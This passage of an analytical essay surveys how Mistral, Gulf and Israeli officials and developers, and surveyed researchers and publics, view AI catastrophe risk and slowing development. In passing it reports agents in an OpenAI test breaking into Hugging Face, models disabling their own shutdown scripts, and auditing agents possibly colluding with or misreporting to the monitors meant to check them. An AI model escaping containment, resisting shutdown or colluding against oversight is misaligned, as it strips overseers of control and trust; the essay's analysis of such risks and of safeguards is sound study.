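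Mistral was relaxed about misuse early on. When it released its first model in September 2023, it posted a download link and noted that the model had no moderation mechanisms. The model was small, and many developers of open models would have done the same. Releasing a system as capable as Mythos in this way would be harder to justify.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Mistral, which hopes to reach €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, 3% would be about €30 million. The company plans to spend more than 30 times that on research and development this year, so it could afford the fine. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market, where Mistral makes about three-quarters of its sales.

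## Do developers and governments in the Middle East see the same dangers?

Emirati officials say AI carries real risks, but they don't think slowing it down is the right response. In October 2026 one asked for independent tests of frontier models, and another wanted to hold their developers liable for harm. The danger they explain most carefully is dependence, in which a country runs its robots or hospitals on a foreign model it can't inspect or change. Mensch has a similar worry about Europe. The Gulf states' interests are more mixed than his, because they also host data centres for American companies and own shares in American laboratories.

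### Builders, hosts and investors

Besides TII and G42, Abu Dhabi has the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which publishes the K2 models. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN took over ALLaM, an Arabic-language model that the government's data and AI authority, SDAIA, had begun. In Israel, AI21 Labs has trained the Jamba family of language models. Like Mistral, these developers would gain from a slowdown that applied only to the leaders, but lose from one that kept all developers in their current relative positions.

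Hosting data centres gives a country a different interest. In May 2025 G42 and OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi, which is as much computing power as Mistral hopes to have in 2030. A host earns more when American companies need more computers, but a slowdown might not hurt it much, because data centres also run finished models for customers, which is called inference. Matt Swalley of the storage company Vdura expects inference to make up 90% of AI workloads by 2030, according to Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026). Swalley sells equipment to data centres, so he has a reason to be optimistic about them, but if he is even roughly right, slower training would leave most of a host's business intact.

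Gulf states that host data centres also have to worry about war. On 3 November Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister of state for AI, said the government planned to designate data centres as critical infrastructure and protect them during conflicts. In Khaleej Times' *UAE AI minister Al Olama sees industry consolidating* (2026), he says the recent regional conflict made officials "plan differently", but the country is "doubling down on building infrastructure".

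Gulf funds have also bought stakes in several American AI laboratories. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala set up in 2024, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's funding round of September 2025, and HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI early in 2026. Such investors profit from fast growth, but they could lose their money if an accident ruined a company or led governments to ban its products.

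In January 2025, Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, told CNBC that nobody yet appreciated how much AI would disrupt jobs and every industry, and that its risks were not fully known. According to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetés érkezett* (2025), he was still broadly optimistic, and Mubadala was investing in AI, data centres and chip manufacturing. It also planned to keep investing in China. Because Mubadala has money in both China and the United States, it has less reason than Amodei to care which of them leads.

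Amodei has needed this money too. In a July 2025 memo that Wired obtained, he told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf capital. He wanted the investments to be purely financial, so that the investors would gain no leverage over the company. Gulf governments now help pay for the work that Amodei wants to slow down, though I know of no evidence that any Gulf fund has tried to control how fast a laboratory works.

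### Al Bannai's case for testing

Faisal Al Bannai advises the president of the UAE and is secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the Abu Dhabi government body that TII belongs to. At a conference in Abu Dhabi on 6 October 2026, he told CNN's Becky Anderson that "nobody is going to slow down". He thought it more practical to ask how governments and independent bodies should test frontier models, especially once companies put them in critical systems.

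Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026) reports that a UAE official doesn't want a developer to be the only judge of whether its own model is safe. He asked for independent reviews, common benchmarks and safety standards that change with the technology. He also wanted scrutiny to depend on what the AI is used for, so a model that controls traffic would be checked more closely than one that writes emails.

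Amodei and Al Bannai agree that outsiders should check the developers' work, but they differ on when the checking should start. Amodei wants evaluators inside the company while it trains a model, whereas Al Bannai's examples all concern models already in use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, so a system that reserved its strictest checks for hospitals and roads might have missed them.

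Anderson asked Al Bannai about the problem that the Emirati government can be an investor, regulator, customer and builder of AI at once. Sometimes one person holds several of these roles. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, has chaired G42, MGX and the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. Al Bannai acknowledged the tension but said governments could not wait for a perfect formula, "because nobody will wait". That is a reason to start testing soon, but it doesn't show who in Abu Dhabi would be independent enough to fail a model from G42 or TII.

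### Al Olama's "cautious optimism"

Al Olama went further than Al Bannai in an interview with CNBC that October. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, he said the UAE would not slow AI down or ask companies to stop progress, and that obstructing innovation was entirely the wrong way to deal with the technology. He thought the global debate had taken a dangerous turn towards pessimism and called his own country's position "cautious optimism".

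When asked about the recent leaks and break-ins involving AI laboratories, he said that people greatly exaggerate what the systems can do and their effects. He accepted that there were risks but ruled out general destruction. He is right that the July break-in did little damage, but the hacking skills that OpenAI's agents showed in it are harder to dismiss.

He also objected to the word "labs", which he said makes companies sound like non-profit institutions working for the public good when they are businesses looking for revenue. He would rather discuss how to hold them accountable than whether the technology is dangerous.

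This last point is less of a disagreement with the Americans than it sounds, because Amodei also writes in his second essay that AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. If an agent disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue, and fear of such lawsuits would make developers more careful. But no company could pay for mass death, so the threat of a lawsuit does little more to make developers careful once a possible disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company. Al Olama can set this problem aside because he has ruled out the disaster, but anyone who shared Hubinger's estimate would have to address it.

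On 14 October Al Olama discussed global rules at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai. He said the debate over whether to slow down or speed up was over ("that train has left the station") and cited Trump's determination not to lose a race with China. In Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026), he said governments should begin with the worst dangers, and the first he named was weapons that choose whom to kill. He said there is little debate that machines shouldn't make such decisions, yet countries have not agreed even on that. A country that signs an agreement its adversary refuses puts itself at a disadvantage.

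The two Emiratis reject a slowdown on different grounds. Al Bannai's only stated objection is that it won't happen, so he could still think it would be a good idea. Al Olama also predicts this, but he told CNBC that holding back innovation would be a mistake, an objection that would remain even if Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down.

Al Olama also said that no AI agent in his government may make decisions that affect a person's livelihood, "especially at this point, because we don't know the true capabilities of technology". That is a sensible reason for caution, but it is hard to reconcile with his confidence on CNBC that people exaggerate those capabilities. If nobody knows what the systems can do, the people who are alarmed could be either overestimating or underestimating them.

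### From catastrophe to acceleration

Al Olama used to put more weight on the dangers. The National reported his warning in 2023 under the title *Big catastrophe looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*. A year later he told another Dubai meeting that governments must set boundaries for AI or risk losing control of it (Alomar, 2024, *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*). By April 2025 he was saying that the UAE's approach was acceleration and that it would not get caught up in the debate between regulation and innovation, according to Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week*.

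The change may be smaller than these headlines suggest. In 2024 he was talking about governments failing to govern a technology, which can happen without a machine resisting its operators. The Chinese word *shikong* has the same ambiguity. What he says also depends heavily on his audience. At the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, he said that AI must be accessible to "the many ... not just the few" to avoid tyranny. The National (2026) adds that he wanted an independent judiciary so that institutions like the UN could shape AI's future. In September, at a business event in Dubai, he said that too much attention to regulation can hide AI's practical benefits (Khaleej Times, *Excessive focus on AI regulation can overshadow its practical benefits*, 2026).

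He still wants global rules, and at the October forum he asked governments to set a firm deadline for them. He recalled warnings in 2019 that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and said that the UAE had since discussed AI at the G20, the G7 and the UN without seeing a consensus. After nine years as minister, he did not want to look back in another nine and find no progress. He does not seem indifferent to the risks. He seems to think that countries might agree on a few extreme uses but never on the speed of AI development.

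### Why a foreign model can be a danger in itself

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can run, inspect and change without another country's permission. Governments often use the phrase for industrial policy. Al Bannai turns it into an argument about safety, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a country installs another country's model in a robot.
2. The robot may do its job well, but its owners don't understand what is happening inside the model.
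3. They therefore can't know its limits, or the rare situations in which it becomes dangerous.
4. They also can't control its weights, so they can't correct what they find.

He said such a country is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box". In his view, owning the intellectual property doesn't solve the problem unless the country can also test, modify and further develop the technology.

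The worry about control seems to me stronger than the worry about knowledge. Customers who don't hold a model's weights can lose access to it, as happened when Anthropic withdrew its best models worldwide after the American order of June 2026. A country that keeps a copy of a model on its own computers can go on using it whatever Washington decides.

Holding a model's weights does much less to help a country understand it. OpenAI had the weights of the models that broke into Hugging Face, and it still didn't foresee what they would do. The weights are billions of numbers, and researchers can so far explain only a small part of how those numbers produce the model's behaviour. Having the weights is still useful, because a country can then run tests that a customer can't, and retrain the model if the tests go badly.

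Building a model at home doesn't always give a country full control over it either. MBZUAI and G42 built the reasoning model K2 Think, released in September 2025, on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. They can modify and run it without anyone's permission, which meets part of Al Bannai's test, but it inherited whatever behavior Alibaba had trained into Qwen.

In practice the UAE accepts some dependence. Al Bannai said the country adopts the best closed models and builds its own open ones, and Al Olama wants early access to frontier technology along with control of sensitive data. This is a reasonable compromise for a small country, but it leaves the UAE relying on models it cannot inspect for its most capable AI, and a slowdown in San Francisco would delay its access to new ones.

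### AgentGuard, TRACE and smaller models

TII is working on ways to limit what an agent can do even if nobody fully understands the agent. One is AgentGuard, which Al Bannai described as a layer of "circuit breakers" and filters to keep agents from taking actions they shouldn't. He admitted that it would not cover every case and called it "better than nothing". China's TC260 has also proposed circuit breakers, and has since described models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, so AgentGuard will have to work on agents that may try to bypass it.

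The other is TRACE, an open technical standard that TII joined as a founding collaborator in August 2026, together with the chipmakers AMD and Intel and the American company OPAQUE. It uses the computer's hardware to record which model ran, under which policies, and what kinds of data were involved, so that others can verify the record without trusting whoever operates the system. WAM's *TII joins TRACE as founding collaborator to advance sovereign AI trust* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency, explains that a domestic data centre isn't enough because it establishes where the computing happens, but not whether the approved model and rules stayed in force.

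This is usually left out of discussions of sovereignty, and TRACE addresses it sensibly. It can't show that the approved model was safe, and it moves some of the trust from the operator to the hardware makers, two of which are American.

TII has turned away from the largest models. In September 2023 it released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters. Its newer Falcon-H1 models have between 500 million and 34 billion, and some specialised versions have as few as 90 million. Al Bannai said that TII had at first competed at the frontier, but that 70% or 80% of what businesses need "is not an extremely large model that can boil the ocean".

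Small models are usually less capable of hacking or helping to design a weapon, so TII has probably reduced the danger from its own products. But it did so for the commercial reason Al Bannai gave, not out of fear, and it could return to the frontier if its customers stopped wanting something cheaper.

### G42's framework and TII's unkept promise

G42 has published a frontier safety framework, announced in February 2025. It had help from METR and SaferAI, the French nonprofit that had ranked Mistral near the bottom a few months earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the 12 companies that had such a policy in December 2025, and G42 is the only one from the Middle East.

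The framework has thresholds for two dangerous capabilities. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. G42 has also set up a public leaderboard that scores models for cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, according to Fast Company Middle East.

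As a model becomes more dangerous, G42 is supposed to apply stricter safeguards, at four levels. METR quotes the rules for preventing misuse, and G42 summarises the ones for protecting the model's weights:

| Level | Preventing misuse after release | Protecting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant security risk, so G42 may publish the model |
| 2 | Even a determined user can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful attacks | Access controls and simulated attacks |
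| 3 | The model resists sophisticated jailbreaks | Encryption, and access only with several people's approval |
| 4 | The model resists concerted attempts that have state support | Maximum security measures |

G42 says it will add safeguards, change how a model behaves or limit its deployment if the model approaches a threshold. According to METR's comparison, the framework also includes conditions for halting both deployment and development. Amazon's and xAI's policies had conditions only for halting deployment, so on paper G42 promised more than two much larger companies. G42 also promised a governance board, yearly external reviews and yearly transparency reports.

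G42's thresholds don't include loss of control. G42 announced that they covered "autonomous decision-making risks", but its own summary lists autonomous operation and manipulation only as potential future additions. Meta's policy had the same two main subjects as G42's, so the omission isn't unique to the UAE. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Korean company Naver did include misalignment or loss of control.

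G42's safeguards have a related weakness. G42 wrote its misuse rules for products it has released to customers, and its security rules to prevent theft of its weights. In July, OpenAI's model got out before the company had released it. A G42 model with the same hacking skills ought to cross the cyber threshold, which would at least alert the company, but the published levels don't say how to contain such a model during testing.

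TII has published less. It signed the same pledge as G42 at Seoul in 2024, but at the end of 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among the signatories without a framework. When TII signed, its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, said that safety had to stay central to the technology's development and that TII was committed to open-source models, as The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024) reports.

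Those two commitments will conflict if TII ever trains a dangerous model. METR points out that safeguards on a released model work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. G42's framework at least specifies which models the company may publish. TII's current models are small enough that the conflict may not be urgent, but Al Bannai, who asks other developers to accept outside judgement, could ask TII to state in writing how it would resolve it.

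### Rules for developers and rules for the government

Al Olama told CNBC that the UAE already has regulations that are "proactive" but not restrictive, and that no other country has rules exactly like them. He believes they keep AI from getting out of control. The best-known are fairly modest. The national AI charter of 2024 sets out 12 principles but no penalties. A 2021 data protection law covers personal information. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own laws, has had a rule since 2023 for autonomous systems that process such information. None of these requires developers to test models for hacking skills or resistance to shutdown, whereas Europe's code of practice requires this of Mistral.

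The government is stricter about its own use of AI. It wants agents to deliver half of federal services within two years. Officials first reviewed all government services and found that about 70%, such as passport renewals, could tolerate some use of AI. The government is not considering the other 30% for automation, such as decisions about somebody's livelihood, because the risk of an error was too high.

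Every agent must also connect to an "Agent Control Tower", which logs each of its actions and "thoughts". Al Olama says in WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) that both people and other agents audit the agents. The log should make it easier to find out what went wrong. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acted, and auditing agents may share the faults of the agents they audit. They might also collude with them, a risk that Shanghai AI Lab's framework covers.

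The Emirati government shows a kind of caution by limiting where AI agents may act, but it leaves the companies that build them to decide how quickly the agents become more capable.

### Saudi Arabia, Israel and Qatar

HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said he wants Saudi Arabia to become the world's third-largest provider of AI, after the United States and China. In 2023, SDAIA published AI ethics principles that sort uses of AI into four levels of risk, from little or none to unacceptable. The approach resembles the EU's, but the principles are voluntary. HUMAIN, which was founded only in 2025, was not among the 12 companies on METR's December 2025 list.

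A Saudi draft law from April 2025 would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom under their own countries' laws. The draft was mainly meant to attract customers who worry about their data. It might also mean that an American company training a model near Riyadh would follow American safety rules, and would face no such rules on matters where America has none.

Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave the region's starkest warning in September 2023, when he told the UN General Assembly that self-taught machines might one day control people and asked the leading nations to deal with AI's dangers quickly despite their rivalry. He was describing loss of control, two months after Zeng Yi's warning to the Security Council. The speech had little visible effect on Israeli policy. That December his government adopted an approach that leaves AI to each industry's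 regulators and favours voluntary standards over a general law.

This fear also led Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who grew up partly in Jerusalem, to found Safe Superintelligence in 2024, with offices in California and Tel Aviv. Its founders said they would build only a safe superintelligence, and would advance its capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It is an American company, so I wouldn't treat it as representative of Israeli developers. But it shows that someone can take the danger as seriously as Amodei does and conclude that the right response is to build quickly.

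Qatar matters mostly as an investor, though its researchers have also built an Arabic-language model called Fanar. It launched a global alliance for AI ethics at the UN dialogue in July 2026, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. "Ethics" can cover anything from biased hiring software to autonomous weapons, so the launch is poor evidence of what Qatari officials think about catastrophic risks from AI. Qatar's stake in Anthropic isn't much better evidence, since a fund could invest because it trusts the company's caution or because it expects the price to rise.

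### American chips and American conditions

Gulf governments can't set the pace of their AI development alone, because since October 2023 American companies have needed a licence to sell their most advanced AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Israel was exempt. Officials in Washington feared that the chips would end up in China, or that Chinese companies would use them remotely through Gulf data centres.

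G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both China and the United States. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement supported by the US and UAE governments. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

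These conditions are hard to reconcile with sovereign AI. TII can inspect and change every parameter of a Falcon model, but it would need Washington's permission to get the chips to train a much larger one. Buying Chinese chips instead might put its American supplies at risk. By Al Bannai's standard, the UAE is still partly a hostage, because it now depends on foreign hardware instead of foreign models.

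The licences also give the United States a way to slow AI development in the Gulf without Al Olama's agreement. American officials wrote them to keep chips away from China, but could add other conditions, such as a duty to report very large training runs. Amodei already wants to stop Chinese developers from using data centres in other countries, which would require hosts in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh to know who their customers are and what those customers are training. Gulf companies that have promised to report to Washington about their chips may find such conditions hard to refuse.

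## What do surveys of researchers and the public show?

About half of AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and just over half of Americans think it at least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity. People in China are much happier with AI products than people in France or the United States. But someone can like a chatbot and still expect later models to escape control, and pollsters have asked different questions in different countries, so these results don't establish that people in China are less afraid of AI. No large survey seems to have sampled the developers of frontier models country by country.

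### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It ran the latest wave in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The best-known question asks how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the new wave, gives the latest answers:

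| | 2023 wave | 2024 wave |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | about 15% | about 10% |
| Median answer on extinction or loss of power | 5% | 10% |
| Average answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled, but opinion probably moved less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. In 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question. In 2024, the share was 51% across three phrasings combined. A minority with very high estimates pulls up the average, which rose by only about two points.

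The median researcher's 10% covers more outcomes than Evan Hubinger's similar estimate, which was for the death of every human within a decade. The AI Impacts question sets no deadline and also counts futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so a researcher who answers 10% could be far less worried than Hubinger.

The low response rate is a serious problem. The true share of researchers who would give a chance of 10% or more could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of those who ignored the 2024 invitation would, to about 95%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is believable, but the answers alone can't rule out a share of 30%. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI would be less likely to open the survey, but acknowledged that AI Impacts had tried to reduce this bias.

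Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a different objection, discussing the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. The movement's critics say that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination and lost privacy today. Mensch makes a similar complaint about American executives. The article's objection is a reason to look closely at how AI Impacts words its questions, but it isn't evidence of what the researchers who didn't reply think.

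Researchers who accept the danger don't necessarily want a slowdown. When AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen only from 5% to 9%. So the Hong Kong panel's combination of real concern and opposition to a slowdown is not unique to China.

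These answers came long before the Hugging Face break-in. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online, and almost 40% wanted the most advanced systems to develop more slowly, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the survey doesn't show that the year's events changed researchers' minds. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible.

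### Do researchers in Asia answer differently?

The headline figures on extinction combine answers from researchers in every country, and Portfolio gives no regional breakdown of the 2024 wave. An older regional breakdown covers timing instead. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers from Asia expected this within about 30 years, and those from North America within about 74.

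That result is dated, and "Asia" is not the same as China, but it fits poorly with the idea that Chinese researchers are calm because they have always thought advanced AI was far away.

By the end of 2024 the median date for all respondents had moved forward to 2042. In December 2025 Zhang Yaqin estimated that "truly autonomous general intelligence" was 15 to 20 years away, which means between 2040 and 2045. That may not be quite the same milestone, but his timing is close to the international median. Amodei, who expects dangerous swarms of agents within a year, is much further from it.

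### Why one survey finds 10% and another 3%

Responsible AI UK asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their greatest worry. Only 3% named an out-of-control AI that threatens human existence, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the organisation's account of the results, calls the low figure for existential threat a corrective to media hype.

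The two surveys' findings can both be right, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts found the same order when it asked how much concern various possible harms deserved over the next thirty years. Some 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

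Like many researchers, Mensch ranks manipulation above runaway machines. He also describes the extreme risks as science fiction, which is a less common view, since nearly half the respondents thought those risks deserved at least substantial concern.

A small change in a question's wording can shift forecasts more than a year of events does. When AI Impacts asked in what year machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply, the median answer was 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. An occupation is mostly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year difference. Since one group's answers can vary this much with the wording, I wouldn't put much weight on a gap of a few years between two countries.

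Some respondents may also be answering questions they have hardly thought about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many experts highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts also tended to be the least familiar with these ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read them.

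*Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) includes a questionnaire for people who work in AI in China. One question asks how probable it is that AI will contribute to "harm of people at large in the mid-term". The question does not separate different kinds of harm, so Chen Deli of DeepSeek, who fears mass unemployment, and Zeng Yi, who fears extinction, could both answer "very".

### What Americans tell pollsters

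American pollsters ask about catastrophe directly. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for people to control. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

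Nearly a year later, after the industry's own warnings, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, so the poll doesn't show that people worry most about losing control of AI. One interviewee, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* but said he worried mainly about losing his job.

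In the same poll, 45% of respondents cared strongly about competition with other countries, including 63% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian report on the same 2,140 interviews. In a separate survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter rules, 65% wanted American companies to pace development even if China didn't agree to, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. This suggests that many Americans would drop the condition that Amodei attaches to a slowdown. But they may not have considered what he thinks a Chinese lead would mean, and an advocacy group's poll deserves some caution.

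Public opinion is a poor guide to what experts in the same country think. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found less optimism in both groups, but practitioners were again more hopeful, with 33% taking a favourable view of the long term, compared with 10% of the public. The 39-point gap in Pew's figures would look like a deep cultural difference if it were between two countries.

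### Comparing countries

The usual evidence for such a difference is a question from the polling company Ipsos. It asks whether people agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. A wave from late 2021 covered four of the six countries that matter most here:

| Country | Agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|
| China | 78% |
| Saudi Arabia | 76% |
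| United States | 35% |
| France | 31% |
| United Arab Emirates | not surveyed |
| Israel | not surveyed |

That survey was conducted a year before ChatGPT's release. By the 2024 wave, which Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reproduces, agreement had risen to 83% in China, 41% in France and 39% in the United States. All three countries had become more positive, but the gap between China and the other two had barely changed.

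Other polls show a similar pattern. A study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries, including all six countries compared here, in late 2024 and early 2025. About three in five people in emerging economies, a group that includes China and the Gulf states, were willing to trust AI, compared with about two in five in advanced economies. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. Half of Americans were more concerned, tied with Italians for the highest share. The survey covered France and Israel but not China, the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

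None of these questions mentions catastrophe. Someone in Shanghai who agrees with the Ipsos statement may be thinking of a translation app or a robot vacuum cleaner, and someone who is nervous about AI products may fear fraud or a bad medical diagnosis. Even people who think carefully about AI can be both hopeful and afraid. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

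Questions about specific dangers can change which country looks more worried. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) asked 60 people in China and 52 in Germany to judge statements about AI in ten years' time. Germany isn't France, but the study did ask about loss of control. Zero is neutral on its scales. A negative value means that respondents thought the development bad, and a positive risk score means that they thought it risky:

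| "In 10 years, AI…" | Value, China | Value, Germany | Risk, China | Risk, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | −20.8 | −15.4 | 16.7 | 38.5 |
| can no longer be controlled by people | −3.7 | −66.7 | 6.7 | 70.4 |

Judging by their value ratings, the Chinese respondents disliked AI in personnel offices slightly more than the Germans did, but they disliked the idea of losing control of AI far less. They also thought AI was unlikely to become uncontrollable within ten years, while the Germans were neutral. The think tank CAICT also doubts that this will happen soon, but it rates the possible harm as very high, whereas the Chinese respondents hardly seemed to mind the prospect.

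The sample is far too small for firm conclusions. Judging by the averages, probably only about ten people in each country rated each statement, so the five-point difference on hiring could easily be chance. The gap on loss of control is harder to attribute to chance, but so few respondents can't represent China's 1.4 billion people.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, has a much larger Chinese sample of about 900 people. On average, they agreed both that AI would greatly expand China's economy (5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7) and, slightly more strongly, that machines must never decide over life and death without human control (5.5).

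But the same people found it fairly appropriate for a military AI to detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention (5.0). Some may have been thinking of empty vehicles. Others may tend to agree with most items on a questionnaire, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. If that habit is common, it also inflates the high Chinese scores on the benefits of AI.

### Who answers, and how freely

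Ipsos recruits most of its respondents online, and it warns that in countries such as China and Saudi Arabia its samples are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Such people are more likely to use AI at work and to benefit from it. Factory workers in Henan who might lose their jobs to robots are less likely to be on the panel, so the true gap between China and France may be smaller than the table shows.

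Surveys in the UAE are also hard to interpret because roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners. A representative sample would consist mostly of people from India, Pakistan, the Philippines and elsewhere, so it would be weak evidence of what Emirati citizens think, and weaker evidence of what officials like Al Olama think.

Translation also affects survey answers. If a Chinese questionnaire uses the ambiguous word *shikong* for loss of control, some respondents will picture a broken robot and reasonably rate the risk as modest.

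Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise official policy. Political scientists measure this reluctance with a list experiment. They give one group a list of harmless statements and a second group the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone revealing their own answer. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that support for the Communist Party was above 90% when they asked directly, and between 50% and 70% with this method.

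Opinions about AI are less dangerous to express than opinions about the Party, so the distortion is probably smaller, and it may depend on the question. Chinese officials now warn that AI could escape control, so respondents can share that fear without contradicting them. Saying that AI is developing too fast is more awkward because the government calls innovation the first priority. A Chinese version of the AP-NORC question might therefore understate support for a slowdown, even if people answered a question about loss of control honestly.

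### The developers nobody has sampled

The surveys mostly miss the few thousand people who build frontier models, whose fears matter most to a slowdown. AI Impacts finds its respondents through conference and journal papers. Frontier companies have published fewer papers in recent years, so their researchers are probably under-represented.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies, too few to compare American developers with Chinese ones. Among the specialists whose region is known, 91 came from North America and 76 from Europe, but only 17 came from Asia and 6 from the Middle East. NDTV reports that what appears to be the same study estimated a 10% chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm within five years if no further safeguards are added. The study defines catastrophic harm as more than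 a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so Amodei's botnet could qualify through financial losses alone.

Surveys of volunteers would not fill the gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of the AI Impacts extinction question from people who attended a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Before the discussion, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced since 2023, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

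In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposed surveying AI experts in the United States and China on what the risks are and how best to address them. It predicted many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but said the survey might reveal unexpected agreement between the two countries. The proposal suggests that no good survey of this kind existed at the time.

Answering the question properly would require asking staff at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and TII the same narrow questions, and convincing them that neither their employer nor their government would see the answers. That would be difficult in San Francisco and much harder in Hangzhou. A poll showing that 83% of people in China like AI products is almost no evidence of whether DeepSeek's engineers fear losing control of a model. Their technical papers and the company's conduct are better evidence.

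## How can a rival make a worried developer keep going?

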